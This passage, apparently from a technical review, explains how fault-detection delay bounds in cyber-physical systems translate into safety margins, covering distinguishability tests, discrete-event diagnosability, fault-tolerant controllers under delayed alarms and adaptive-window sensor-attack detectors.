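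While the machine runs, the monitor checks whether the healthy model could have produced the last T samples. It searches for a starting state, a sequence of modes and noise values within the bounds that would produce exactly these readings. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables (here the choice of mode) can only be 0 or 1. If the program has no solution, the monitor raises an alarm. When the system is healthy, its actual starting state, modes and noise are always a solution, so the test never raises a false alarm as long as the bounds are correct.

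### Computing T before the machine runs

To find T, the designer has a solver search for a single sequence of inputs and readings that both models could have produced, each with its own states, modes and noise. If the solver finds one, the designer adds a sample to the length and tries again. T is the first length at which the solver finds none.

The 2017 method also computes how much the noise in the two models must differ for their readings to match. The solver minimises the largest such difference, and dividing the result by its upper bound gives a distinguishability index between 0 and 1. An index near 1 means that the models can be confused only if the noise is close to its limits, so a few more samples should separate them. If the index levels off below 1 as T grows, Harirchi, Yong and Ozay take this as a sign that no finite T guarantees detection. In one of their examples, it levels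 off after about five samples. The fault becomes detectable if the noise is kept below that level, which gives the designer a target for better sensors.

A plateau does not prove that no finite T is enough. Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that ruling out every finite T means proving that the reachable sets of two switched systems always overlap. For many problems of this kind, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always find the answer. For two models with one mode each, n states, and no noise or inputs, a single check at T = 2n + 1 settles the question.

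### Why the alarm comes within T samples

The proof assumes that a fault, once it begins, does not go away.

1. The fault begins at sample s.
2. The samples from s to s + T − 1 all come from the faulty machine, so together they form a recording of length T that the fault model can produce.
3. Because the models are T-distinguishable, the healthy model cannot produce this recording.
4. At sample s + T − 1 the monitor checks exactly these samples, finds no healthy explanation and raises the alarm, unless it has already done so.

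The monitor therefore detects the fault within T samples, counting the first faulty one, so the alarm comes at most T − 1 steps after that sample. The same bound holds for a monitor with a longer window, because a model that is inconsistent with part of a recording is also inconsistent with the full recording. A single monitor can therefore use the largest T among the listed faults and still detect each fault within that fault's own T.

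Identifying a fault can take longer than detecting it, because two faulty machines may both differ from the healthy one and still resemble each other. Let I_ij be the number of samples needed to distinguish fault i from fault j. The system can identify fault i within the larger of T_i and the largest I_ij over all j. After the alarm, a separate monitor for each listed fault checks whether that fault's model fits the data, until only one model remains.

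### A cooling system and a heated building

Harirchi, Yong and Ozay apply the method to the cooling system of one zone of a building, sampled every 10 minutes. The sensors measure temperature and humidity, and the monitor doesn't receive the commands that turn the chiller on and off. The table gives the bounds for three faults.

| Fault | Detected within | Identified within |
|---|---|---|
| Fan at half speed | 4 samples (40 min) | 4 samples (40 min) |
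| Chiller pump stuck at half speed | 8 samples (80 min) | 16 samples (160 min) |
| Humidity reading too high by 0.005 | 16 samples (160 min) | 16 samples (160 min) |

The monitor can detect the pump fault within 8 samples, but it may need 16 to tell it apart from a faulty humidity sensor. In simulation, it identified each fault within its bound. A variant that uses only data from the alarm onwards and adds samples until one fault model remains identified the faults sooner.

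These bounds describe the worst case, and typical delays can be much shorter. Harirchi and Ozay simulate a building with four rooms, heated by water pipes in two concrete slabs and sampled every 5 minutes. One of the two valves sticks halfway. The bound is 8 samples, but when the fault begins at sample 51, the monitor detects it at sample 53. A reserve still has to cover all 8 samples, because the data are not guaranteed to reveal the fault that quickly.

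The bound also depends on the choice of sensors. With sensors in all the rooms and slabs, 6 samples are enough to detect the stuck valve (the main analysis in the same paper gives 8). With sensors only in the rooms, detection takes more than 100 samples, or over eight hours. A sensor in a slab can therefore let a designer avoid reserving a large margin.

### From a delay bound to a margin

The theorem guarantees an alarm but says nothing about where the machine will be when the alarm comes. To guarantee safety, the designer has to put T into the reserve condition. If computing a response and switching to it take r further steps, the response delay for fault i is at most

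d_i = T_i − 1 + r.

The reserve condition must hold with this delay for every listed fault. The alarm can come at any sample up to the bound, so the state must be in the recoverable set at every step when the backup controller might take over, not just at step d_i. The time the monitor needs to solve its program counts towards r.

If the backup controller depends on which fault has occurred, the identification bound replaces T_i. For the chiller pump, the reserve then has to cover 15 steps (150 minutes) instead of 7 (70 minutes), plus the response time in each case.

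Some faults have no finite T because the machine may never use the broken part. In a variant of the heating example, a valve closes normally but opens only halfway. While the pump is off, the readings match those of a healthy building. Harirchi and Ozay therefore start counting when the pump first turns on, and the bound is again 8 samples. In their simulation, the monitor raises no alarm during the 30 samples with the pump off and detects the fault at the next sample, when the pump runs. The fault does no harm until the pump runs, so the reserve only has to cover the time after first use, but it must be available whenever first use might happen.

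### Which fault sets the margin

A single-state plant shows how detection delay and fault size combine. It follows x' = x + u + c + w, with a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.1, and the sensor measures x with an error of at most 0.2. The inputs u come from a fixed plan, so nothing corrects the state before the alarm. The drift c is zero in the healthy plant and a nonzero constant under the fault.

The monitor knows the inputs and can subtract their effect. Over k steps, the disturbance can move a healthy plant by up to 0.1k, and the errors in the first and last readings can add 0.4. The healthy model therefore explains any measured displacement up to 0.1k + 0.4. In the faulty plant the drift contributes kc, but the disturbance can cancel 0.1k of it and the measurement errors can hide another 0.4. Detection is certain once kc − 0.1k − 0.4 exceeds 0.1k + 0.4, that is, once

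k·(c − 0.2) > 0.8.

| Drift c | Steps until detection is certain | Displacement caused by the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 17 | 4.25 |
| 0.22 | 41 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 or less | never | no limit |

If the designer knows only the delay bound, the barely detectable fault needs the largest reserve. A margin sized for the drift of 1 would be less than a quarter of the reserve needed for the drift of 0.22. Drifts above 1 show up after a single step, so only a drift above 9 would need a larger reserve than a drift of 0.22 does.

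The example also shows that the distinguishability index can be misleading. For the drift of 0.22, the index seems to level off, at 0.46 after 10 steps and 0.50 after 20, but it then climbs steadily to 1 after 40 steps. A designer who stopped at step 20 would wrongly conclude that the fault can never be detected with certainty.

For drifts of 0.2 or less, the index does level off, at 0.5 or lower. *Fundamental limitations of sensitivity metrics for anomaly impact analysis in LTI systems* (2025) calls a fault undetectable if some allowed disturbance can mask it, and these drifts meet that definition. An alarm is not guaranteed, so normal operation has to tolerate them permanently. The simplest way is to plan as if the disturbance could reach 0.3 instead of 0.1. Only the planner should use this wider bound, because drifts of up to 0.4 could escape detection if the monitor's healthy model also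 allowed 0.3.

Tolerating a small drift takes a large margin under a fixed plan, because the error grows with every step, but only a small margin with feedback. If the controller sets u to minus the latest reading, the state never moves further than 0.3 + c from zero, so a drift of 0.2 adds only 0.2 to the margin. A drift of 0.22 likewise adds only 0.22, and its 41-step detection time no longer matters. Long detection times require a large margin mainly when nothing counteracts the fault before it is detected.

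Even under the fixed plan, 9.0 is more than the fault can require, because the longest delay and the strongest push from the disturbance cannot happen together. Detection takes 41 steps only if the disturbance opposes the drift throughout, and the state is then 4.9 from the plan. If the disturbance pushes the same way as the drift, the alarm comes within 4 steps, at a displacement of at most 1.3. Before the alarm, the state can be at most 0.8 beyond what the disturbance alone could cause in a healthy plant. The step that triggers the alarm adds at most c.

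A designer who includes the monitor's test in the reachable-set calculation therefore needs an extra margin of at most 0.8 + c. That is 1.02 for the drift of 0.22 and 1.8 for the drift of 1, so the largest drift now sets the margin. These margins are enough only if the backup responds as soon as the evidence is sufficient. If it waits for a fixed diagnosis time of 41 steps, the margin must be 9.0.

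### Noise without bounds and faults not on the list

The guarantee depends heavily on the noise bounds. If the designer assumes a disturbance of at most 0.1 but it can reach 0.12, the drift of 0.22 can go undetected forever, and a healthy plant can set off false alarms. Raising the assumed bound to 0.12 removes the false alarms, but guaranteed detection of the drift of 0.25 then takes 81 steps instead of 17.

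Engineers often model measurement noise as Gaussian, which puts no limit on the size of an error. No finite number of steps T then guarantees detection, because some sequence of errors could explain any recording. *Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (Anguluri, 2026) studies this case for a brief impulse that strikes an unknown input at an unknown time. Its test keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen value whatever the starting state, but it detects the fault only with some probability.

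Not knowing the starting state also hides part of the fault. For a plant that adds up its inputs, like the one in the drift example, if a fault strikes after t of N readings, only a fraction t/N of its signal energy can be distinguished from the effect of a different starting state. After 5 of 100 readings, that is only 5 per cent, because the monitor has had few readings from which to estimate the normal level. Anguluri also finds in simulations that identifying the faulty input can be harder than detecting the fault.

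A designer can still use T with unbounded noise by choosing limits that the noise rarely exceeds, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability. The drift of 0.22 needs a window of 42 samples. If each sample independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limits, about 0.4 per cent of such windows contain at least one sample that does.

The second strong assumption is that the designer has listed every fault. The monitor doesn't need the list, since it tests only whether the healthy model fits. As Harirchi and Ozay note, it can therefore detect faults that nobody modelled. But without a model of the fault, the designer can't calculate T, and so can't calculate how large the reserve should be.

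Daniels, Teutsch and colleagues (2025), in *Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults*, consider a complete list of faults impractical to obtain, so they assume that a fault changes the numbers in the system's equations to unknown values within a known range. Their monitor keeps the set of all values that fit the data so far, and it detects a fault when the healthy values drop out of the set or the set becomes empty. A machine running steadily near its target produces little information, so the controller also chooses inputs that shrink the set. In simulation, this method detected and identified faults faster than passive monitoring.

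A range of possible faults usually includes some that are too small to detect with certainty, so no single finite T covers the whole range. Daniels and colleagues instead use robust planning, which keeps the state within its limits for every system in the set. This guarantees safety during a detection delay only if the set still contains the faulty system. A set that has been narrowed using healthy data may no longer contain it, as with the leaking water tank, where the algorithm had removed the leak from its models before the valve broke. The method still needs a bound on the disturbance.

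For nonlinear systems, the monitor itself may add to the delay. *Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) replaces the exact set of values that fit the data with a simpler, larger set. If this set is too large, it can still overlap with the values that fit the faulty data, and the monitor misses the fault.

### Diagnosis within K steps when observations arrive late

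Some machines are easier to describe by events than by numbers. A discrete event system moves between a finite number of states through events such as "fan starts" or "temperature reached". The monitor observes only some events, and faults are not among them. The system is K-diagnosable if, K steps after any fault, every sequence of events that fits the observations contains the fault. K-diagnosability is the counterpart of T-distinguishability, with events in place of sensor readings.

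Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, allow observations to reach the monitor several steps late. In their example of an air heating unit, a sensor reports dust, the fan begins to vibrate unobserved, and the fan then fails, also unobserved. One step later, a sensor reports a high temperature. With K = 3 and observations up to 2 steps late, the monitor always receives the temperature report in time. If observations can be 3 steps late, the monitor may receive only the dust report within 3 steps of the failure, and that report also fits a fan that has not yet failed, but K = 4 would be enough.

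To check larger systems, Wang and colleagues build an automaton that tracks every state the system might be in and the maximum number of steps left before the decisive observation arrives. The system passes if and only if this maximum has always reached zero by the Kth step after a fault.

Late messages can also make events harder to put in order. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) studies two monitors that share their observations. In a simpler version of the heating unit, one monitor observes temperature and the other air flow. Normally the air flows before the temperature report comes, but after a fan fault the report comes first. Without communication, neither monitor can diagnose the fault within three steps. If messages take at most one step, the temperature monitor can. If messages can take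 two steps, it may not know whether the air flow came first, and the diagnosis depends on the flow monitor.

K counts events, so to use it in the reserve condition a designer also needs the longest possible time between events. If that is five minutes, three steps can take 15 minutes. In the heating unit with the dust sensor, even an immediate diagnosis may be too late, because the high temperature that reveals the fault may already have damaged the coil. But in this model, dust always leads to a fan failure two steps later. A dust report that is at most two steps late therefore arrives no later than the failure, and the reserve only has to cover the response time.

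## A controller that stays safe without knowing the length of the delay

A designer can turn a bound T on the detection delay into a margin, but for some faults no finite T exists. Until an alarm comes, the controller can instead take only actions that would be safe even if the fault had already happened. The designer then doesn't need to know how late the alarm may come. *Provably-Correct Fault Tolerant Control with Delayed Information* (Yang and Ozay, 2017) gives an algorithm for designing such a controller.

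### A fault that does no harm while it is hidden

A late alarm can be harmless in the lost-input plant, x' = 1.2x + u + w with |w| ≤ 0.05 and the control u = −1.2x. The alarm goes off when a reading falls outside ±0.05, so the state stays within that range until then, whether or not the input works.

The disturbance can make this fault permanently undetectable. Suppose the input fails when x = 0.05, and the disturbance is −0.01 from then on. The next state is 1.2 × 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.05, so the state stays there. A healthy plant with a constant disturbance of 0.05 would give the same readings, so no amount of data would distinguish the two. No finite T exists for this fault, but the plant still stays in the range it would have kept with a working input.

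Such luck seldom lasts. If the disturbance is equally likely to take any value within its bounds, the chance of an alarm at the next reading is 12·|x|, which is zero at the centre of the normal range and 60 per cent at its edge.

When the alarm comes, |x| is at most 0.11, and six steps remain for computing a response and switching to the backup. The weaker backup from the same example has to take over while |x| is below 0.75, which leaves five steps.

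*Data-driven mode detection and stabilization of unknown switched linear systems* (2023) describes a similar case for machines that jump between several linear modes. The controller looks for a new mode only when the state breaks a bound that must hold in the old one. If the old controller also stabilises the new mode, the bound may still hold, in which case the controller stays in the old mode without detecting the switch.

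Other hidden faults are dangerous. A car whose brakes fail on an empty motorway shows no sign of the fault and is, for the moment, as safe as before. If the driver then closes in on a lorry, which would be safe with working brakes, a crash may become unavoidable. The hidden fault is harmless only if the controller avoids such moves even before it detects the fault.

### Planning for the next fault

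Yang and Ozay model the machine as a finite transition system, which has a finite number of states and actions and, for each state and action, a list of the states that may come next. The designer must allow for every state on the list. A fault replaces these lists with others. Faults are permanent and ordered by severity, and the system gets worse by one level of severity at a time.

Each level has its own requirement, usually a weaker one after a worse fault. Yang and Ozay write the requirements in linear temporal logic, which combines statements about the state with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "always avoid the obstacle, and eventually reach the goal and stay there". The system must meet the requirement of the level at which it finally settles. The winning set of a level contains the states from which some strategy meets that requirement whichever transitions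 occur. It corresponds to the recoverable set, except that a requirement can include goals as well as safety.

If the controller learns of every fault immediately, the algorithm can work backwards from the worst fault. No further fault can follow that one, so the algorithm directly computes its winning set, the states from which some strategy can meet the requirement. For the level before, it adds two conditions to that level's own requirement. The state must always stay in the winning set of the next fault, and the system must never do anything that the next fault's requirement forbids. When the next fault strikes, the system will have broken no rule, and a strategy will exist from its current state. The algorithm repeats this step until it reaches the healthy system.

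The computation this procedure needs grows in proportion to the number of faults, not counting the work of splitting each requirement into its parts. Solving the whole problem as one game would take far more computation, because the combined requirement gets longer with each added fault.

### The uninformed execution horizon

When detection is late, the controller keeps applying the strategy for the old system between the fault and its alarm, while the state moves according to the new system. Yang and Ozay call this period the uninformed execution horizon. It lasts no longer than the bound T for that fault.

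Two things can go wrong in it:

- The system may break the new requirement before the alarm. No later action can then repair it.
- The system may reach a state outside the new winning set. It has broken no rule yet, but no strategy is left that is sure to meet the requirement.

The backward algorithm prevents neither. It ensures that the old strategy keeps the state in the next winning set under the old transitions, but the same action may lead outside that set under the new ones.

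An earlier paper, Paoli and Lafortune's *Safe diagnosability for fault-tolerant supervision of discrete-event systems* (2005), requires the monitor to detect a fault before the failed system can carry out any forbidden sequence of events. Yang and Ozay instead change what the controller does before the alarm. A general method would have to track the set of state and fault combinations that might be the true one, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially. They avoid this by modifying the backward algorithm in two ways, one for each problem.

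### Actions that are safe either way

To make sure that a strategy remains, the algorithm searches the winning set of the next fault for a controlled invariant set, which is a set C where every state has at least one action that keeps the faulty system in C, whichever transition occurs. To find the largest such set, a designer can start with the winning set and delete every state that has no action guaranteed to keep the system in the set. Each deletion may leave other states without a safe action, so the designer repeats the step until no more states need deleting. For each remaining state q, the algorithm also records the list I(q) of all actions that keep the faulty system in C.

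The algorithm then designs the healthy strategy using only the states in C and, at each state q, only the actions in I(q). Suppose the state is in C and the controller takes one of these actions. If the fault hasn't happened, the next state is in C because the healthy strategy never leaves it. If the fault has happened, the next state is in C because the action is in I(q). The same argument applies at each later step, so the state stays in C until the alarm, however long that takes.

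The faulty system may move to a state in C that the healthy strategy could never have reached. The controller then detects that something has changed and can switch to the strategy for the fault.

Yang and Ozay's restriction keeps the state in the recoverable set at every step, so the reserve condition holds for every delay d.

For the lost-input plant with the stronger backup, C is the whole safe set |x| ≤ 1. At |x| ≤ 0.79, the controller may leave the backup actuator idle, because 1.2 × 0.79 + 0.05 is just below 1. Beyond 0.79, it has to push back with the backup actuator, even without an alarm. A nominal controller that follows this rule keeps |x| ≤ 1 even if diagnosis takes a thousand steps. The rule doesn't affect normal operation, because the healthy state never goes beyond 0.05.

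If several faults could come next, the algorithm computes C and I(q) for each and keeps only the states and actions that all of them share. There may be few of these. If one fault requires an open valve at some state and another requires a closed one, the algorithm must exclude that state.

### A one-step margin for rules about the past

A fixed set of permitted states cannot express a requirement that depends on the order of events. For example, if a delivery robot must visit the front desk before entering a storeroom, whether it may be in the storeroom depends on where it has already been.

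Suppose the corridor has cells 1 to 9 and the storeroom starts at cell 10. The healthy robot moves at most one cell per step, and after a fault it may slide two. Yang and Ozay take the region where a statement holds, here "outside the storeroom", and remove every state from which some action could lead out of the region in one step, under either the healthy or the faulty transitions. This removes cells 8 and 9, so the robot plans to stay in cells 1 to 7 until it has visited the desk.

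If the fault occurs at cell 7, the robot may slide to cell 9, which does not yet break the rule. A healthy robot would never be in cell 9 at this point of its plan, so the controller detects the fault at least one step before the robot could enter the storeroom. This is constraint tightening by a single step. Yang and Ozay shrink the regions for every statement in the requirement and for its negation in the same way.

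One step is enough time to notice a fault but not always enough to identify it. The method therefore applies the margin only if the faults form a chain, in which each fault has just one possible successor. In a chain, any departure from the plan shows which fault has occurred. If a fault had two possible successors, the robot in cell 9 might be off plan because of worn wheels or a wet floor, and the right strategy could differ.

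Many requirements don't need this margin. If the system only has to stay in some region at all times, the restriction to C already enforces that, and the faults don't need to form a chain. This covers the common task of avoiding obstacles, reaching a goal and staying there.

### The five-state example

Yang and Ozay illustrate the method with a system that has states q1 to q5, actions a and b, and one possible fault. The letters w, x, y and z mark regions. The healthy system must never enter z, must eventually stay in x for good, and must keep returning to w and y. After the fault, it only has to avoid z and eventually stay in x.

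| State | Regions before the fault | Regions after the fault | Actions allowed under delay | In the winning set, instant detection | In the winning set, delayed detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | none | none | none | no | no |
| q2 | none | none | b | yes | no |
| q3 | x, and one of w and y | x | a, b | yes | yes |
| q4 | x, and the other of w and y | x | a, b | yes | yes |
| q5 | z | z | none | no | no |

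The calculation starts with the faulty system, whose winning set is {q2, q3, q4}. The set excludes q5 because that state is forbidden, and q1 because no strategy guarantees avoiding q5 from there.

With instant detection, the healthy strategy must meet its own requirement, stay in {q2, q3, q4} and never enter z. (Yang and Ozay write the last condition as "never x", but the requirement they take it from forbids z.) The resulting set is again {q2, q3, q4}. The healthy system could do its whole task from q1, but if the fault struck there, the controller could no longer guarantee avoiding q5.

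For delayed detection, the algorithm computes C and the allowed actions. After the fault, the system must avoid a region and reach a goal, so the one-step margin isn't needed. C is the whole set {q2, q3, q4}. At q3 and q4 both actions keep the faulty system inside C, but at q2 only b does.

This removes q2, because the healthy system can complete its task from there only by taking a, which is not on the list. If the fault occurs at q2 and the controller has not yet been notified, the controller takes a, the faulty system may move to q1, and from there it may be unable to avoid q5. With instant detection, the controller would have taken b and the system would have stayed safe. The winning set with delay is therefore {q3, q4}, where the healthy system can alternate between w and y using actions that are also safe after the fault.

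### Why the delay only has to be finite

The calculation of {q3, q4} does not use the length of the delay, so the set is the same however long the alarm takes. The allowed actions keep the state in the next winning set for any length of time. The one-step margin works because breaking the tightened plan is the evidence of the fault.

Yang and Ozay still assume that the delay is finite, because a requirement can include goals that the controller pursues only after an alarm. Safety doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose a robot patrols a building while healthy and must return to its base after a fault. If no alarm ever comes, the robot will keep patrolling without hitting anything, but it will never return to base.

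Sometimes the controller can achieve even the goal without knowing the length of the delay. In the five-state example, a system whose fault stays hidden keeps moving between q3 and q4. Both states lie in x, so it meets the requirement for the faulty system without the controller learning of the fault.

### What the method assumes and costs

The guarantee requires that no second fault occur during the uninformed execution horizon. The actions in I(q) are safe for the healthy system and for the next fault, but if another fault occurs before the alarm, one of those actions could take the state out of the set from which recovery is possible. A designer could also require every action to be safe after two faults, but that would leave fewer actions to choose from.

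The controller must also know the current state exactly; only the fault status can arrive late. If a sensor error could make q2 look like q3, the controller might choose a in the wrong state. Like the bound T, the list I(q) needs a model of the fault, so a fault that nobody has modelled may make an allowed action unsafe.

The requirements are also restricted. When any history that has broken no rule is followed by a run that meets a requirement, the two together must also meet it. "Use the emergency battery at most once" fails this test, because using the battery once before the fault and once after makes two uses.

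The largest drawback is lost performance. Taking a at q2 is safe while the system is healthy, and the healthy system needs a to do its task from there. The controller has to avoid q2 because of a fault that may never happen. A better detector makes q2 usable again only if it removes the delay completely, because the system can move to q1 in one step.

Knowing that the delay is short can be more useful than having a guarantee for every delay. Suppose the lost-input plant is designed not to use its backup actuator before an alarm, and diagnosis takes a fixed time. A steady outward push then eventually drives the state out of any range, so no operating range is safe for every delay. If the designer knows that the delay is three steps, the reserve condition allows |x| ≤ 0.47.

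A five-state example shows the idea but not how the method performs on a real machine, and Yang and Ozay left larger applications for later. *Correct-By-Construction Fault-Tolerant Control*, a University of Michigan doctoral thesis on the same methods, applies the techniques for finite systems to fuel cell cooling. The thesis relies on special structure in the system's equations to make the calculation manageable.

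### From finite states to continuous motion

To use the finite method on a machine with continuous motion, a designer has to divide its states into cells, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Yang and Ozay avoided the cells for linear systems in *Fault-tolerant output-feedback path planning with temporal logic constraints* (2018) by planning paths directly with a mixed-integer linear program. They consider one permanent fault that changes the system's equations, and they assume that a monitor detects it within a known number of steps T.

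The plan contains one sequence of inputs for the healthy system, which ends in a loop that can repeat forever. It also contains a separate sequence for each possible alarm time. The alarm time doesn't determine when the fault began, which could be up to T steps earlier, so the sequence for each alarm time must work for all these starting times.

The controller can stay safe without knowing the delay because an undetected fault can't take the system far. While the system is healthy, a feedback term keeps the state within a distance Δ of the planned path, whatever the disturbance. A larger deviation reveals the fault, so a faulty system also stays within Δ of the path until the alarm. The planner can therefore treat every possible fault as if the system stayed on the healthy path until the alarm.

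With x̄ and ū for the planned state and input, and x̂ for the estimated state, the controller applies u = ū + K·(x̂ − x̄). The distance is

Δ = (D + ‖BK‖·E) / (1 − ‖A + BK‖),

where D bounds the disturbance and E the error in the estimated state. The formula requires ‖A + BK‖ < 1, so that feedback shrinks any deviation. Yang and Ozay choose the gain K that makes Δ smallest. For the lost-input plant, A = 1.2, B = 1 and K = −1.2, and with perfect measurements Δ is 0.05, the range found above. With an estimation error of up to 0.02, it rises to 0.074.

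The state can be further away at the moment of the alarm, because the faulty system has already taken the step that reveals it. With h for healthy and f for faulty, the distance is then at most

Δ + ‖A_h − A_f‖·‖x‖ + ‖B_h − B_f‖·‖u‖ + ‖F_h − F_f‖,

where F is a constant drift. In the lost-input plant only B changes, from 1 to 0, and the last command is at most 0.06. The sum is 0.11, the same value as before.

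The planner creates the margin by enlarging every obstacle by Δ and shrinking every target by Δ. It also plans with a smaller input range to leave ‖K‖·Δ of the actuators' strength for the feedback term. The number of variables and constraints added to handle the delay doesn't grow with T.

Yang and Ozay simulate a robot on a plane, sampled every two seconds, with disturbances of up to 0.25 and T = 3 samples. The fault is a sudden drift. The healthy robot must avoid an obstacle, settle in a goal area and keep visiting two zones. After a fault, it only has to avoid the obstacle and settle in the goal area. The smallest Δ is 0.46. In the simulation, the fault begins at sample 1 and the alarm comes at sample 3. The robot meets its requirements with and without the fault. The healthy robot swings further left than its own task requires, because a faulty robot needs that room to get past the obstacle.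 This detour is the safety margin, and the robot makes it on every trip, even when no fault occurs.

The simulation leaves out the extra distance at the moment of the alarm. Yang and Ozay justify this by assuming that the monitor samples fast enough to report the fault when the state is only slightly more than Δ from the path. The drift appears in their equations as an offset of 1.5 in one component of the robot's velocity. If this offset applies once per two-second sample, the missing term is more than three times Δ, so the margin is sufficient only if the monitor runs much faster than the planner.

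## Detectors that set their delay from the time left before danger

The methods described so far start from a delay and calculate how far from danger the system must stay. The calculation can also be reversed to find how many more steps the system can safely go without an alarm from its current state. The last of these steps is the detection deadline, and a detector can use the time until then to gather evidence. With the stronger backup, the lost-input plant has seven steps left at x = 0.05, four at 0.3, two at 0.5 and one at 0.79.

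A fixed delay tends to be too long near the edge of the safe set and shorter than necessary in the middle, where waiting for more readings would reduce false alarms. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a detector that reacts quickly near danger and waits for more evidence elsewhere. Such a detector must update its detection deadline while the system runs. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator*, explain that designers cannot fix the deadline in advance because it changes with the system's state, and nobody can predict when trouble will start or what state the system will be in.

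Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector of this kind for corrupted sensor readings. The machine still follows its model, but the controller acts on false readings and may steer it towards danger. A deadline estimator computes the time left before danger, an adaptive detector matches its detection delay to that time, and a data logger stores the past readings that both need.

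### Computing the deadline while the system runs

The estimator uses a linear model, x' = Ax + Bu + v, with a disturbance v of size at most ε. A controller that acts on false readings could issue any command, so the estimator allows for every command that the actuators accept. It then computes limits that each state variable cannot pass. After t steps these are

lᵀAᵗx₀ + Σ lᵀAʲBc ± Σ ( ‖(AʲBQ)ᵀl‖₁ + ε·‖(Aʲ)ᵀl‖₂ ), summed over j = 0, …, t − 1.

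The vector l picks out one state variable, c is the middle of the input range, and Q holds half the width of that range for each actuator. The first term is where the starting state x₀ would go without any input. The second adds the effect of the middle command, and the last adds the largest effect that commands and disturbances can have in either direction. The estimator raises t until the limits first touch the unsafe region or t reaches a preset maximum. If the limits first touch the region at step t_d + 1, the deadline is t_d.

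Because the latest readings may be false, the estimator takes as x₀ the most recent state estimate that has already left the detection window without an alarm. It counts the time left before danger from that estimate, since the problem may have begun just after it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the detector on a radio-controlled car that had to keep its speed between 2 and 10 metres per second. Their published model of the car is simple enough to work through by hand. Twenty times a second, the speed changes according to

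speed' = 0.8435 · speed + 0.2995 · u, with u between 0 and 7.7.

The car travels at 4 metres per second. If the controller cuts the input to zero, the speed falls to 2.02 after four steps and 1.71 after five. With full input, it rises to 9.30 after four steps and 10.15 after five. Either way, the car could leave its safe range at the fifth step, so the deadline is four steps, or 0.2 seconds, even without disturbance.

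### Matching the window to the deadline

The detector averages the size of the residuals over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a fixed threshold. It sets the window length equal to the deadline, up to a maximum.

A short window raises more false alarms because a single odd reading has more weight in the average. Suppose the residual is usually 0.04, the threshold is 0.07, and one gust causes a residual of 0.15. The average over a three-step window rises to 0.077 and triggers a false alarm, while the average over a four-step window reaches only 0.068. However, a long window takes longer to detect a real fault. If a fault raises every residual to 0.10, a four-step window needs three faulty readings before the alarm, and a ten-step window needs six.

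If the window shrinks from ten steps to four, the six oldest readings would drop out before the detector had tested them with the stricter short-window test. The detector therefore slides the short window over the older readings before it checks the current step. It needs no extra check when the window grows. The data logger keeps enough past residuals and state estimates for the longest window and discards anything older.

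Zhang and colleagues chose the maximum window length by running 100 tests on a simulated aircraft at each length from 0 to 100 steps. The detector caught the corrupted readings in every run with windows of up to 35 steps. With 40 steps, it missed them in three runs, and they accepted that miss rate.

Zhang and colleagues treat the window length as the maximum detection delay, which is correct only if the fault makes the residuals large enough. In the example above, a fault that raises every residual to 0.06 never triggers an alarm, however long the window is. Harirchi, Yong and Ozay's bound T does not have this problem.

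### Five simulators and a model car

Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive window with a fixed one on five simulated systems. They ran each system 100 times with each of three kinds of faulty sensor reading (wrong, late or out of date). Each row of the table combines the three kinds, for a total of 300 runs. The last two columns count the runs in which the false alarm rate exceeded a set limit.

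| Simulated system | Missed deadlines, adaptive | Missed deadlines, fixed | Too many false alarms, adaptive | Too many false alarms, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | 0 | 293 | 110 | 52 |
| Turning vehicle | 86 | 170 | 124 | 8 |
| Electrical circuit | 0 | 230 | 71 | 52 |
| Electric motor | 3 | 194 | 88 | 53 |
| Quadrotor | 7 | 245 | 85 | 59 |
| All | 96 | 1,132 | 478 | 224 |

The adaptive window missed about 6 per cent of deadlines, compared with 75 per cent for the fixed window, but more than twice as many runs had too many false alarms. The size of the improvement depends on the fixed window used for comparison. A very short one would also meet most deadlines, but it would raise false alarms all the time instead of only near danger.

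Most of the adaptive detector's misses came from one case, the turning vehicle with late readings, where it missed 76 of 100 deadlines. Zhang and colleagues attribute misses to errors that hardly affect the physical system and give the motor's three misses as an example. If that also explains the 76, the vehicle may never have been in danger. The published counts don't show whether it was, because they cover late alarms but not how often the state left the safe set.

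The researchers added 2.5 metres per second to the model car's measured speed. A controller that holds the reading at 4 metres per second then slows the car towards 1.5, below the safe minimum. The adaptive detector had shortened its window and raised an alarm at the first step. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps (1.5 seconds) raised its alarm after the car had left the safe range.

### Reserving time for recovery as well

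Zhang and colleagues set the deadline at the last step before the state could become unsafe, so an alarm raised at the deadline may leave no time to recover. In terms of the reserve condition, the deadline requires the reachable set to stay inside the safe set but not to end in the recoverable set. Xu, Chen and colleagues add the recoverable-set requirement in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

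Xu and colleagues' detector keeps its window at ten steps and changes the threshold instead. At every step, it checks whether the system would still be recoverable at each of the next K steps (they set K to 3), whatever commands the controller issues before then. The recoverable time window is the number of steps that pass this check. The detector uses the highest threshold that keeps all K steps recoverable, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

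A state is recoverable only if some sequence of commands can move the system from that state to a target set around normal operation while keeping it in the safe set. Because the true state is uncertain, the same sequence has to work for every state the system might be in.

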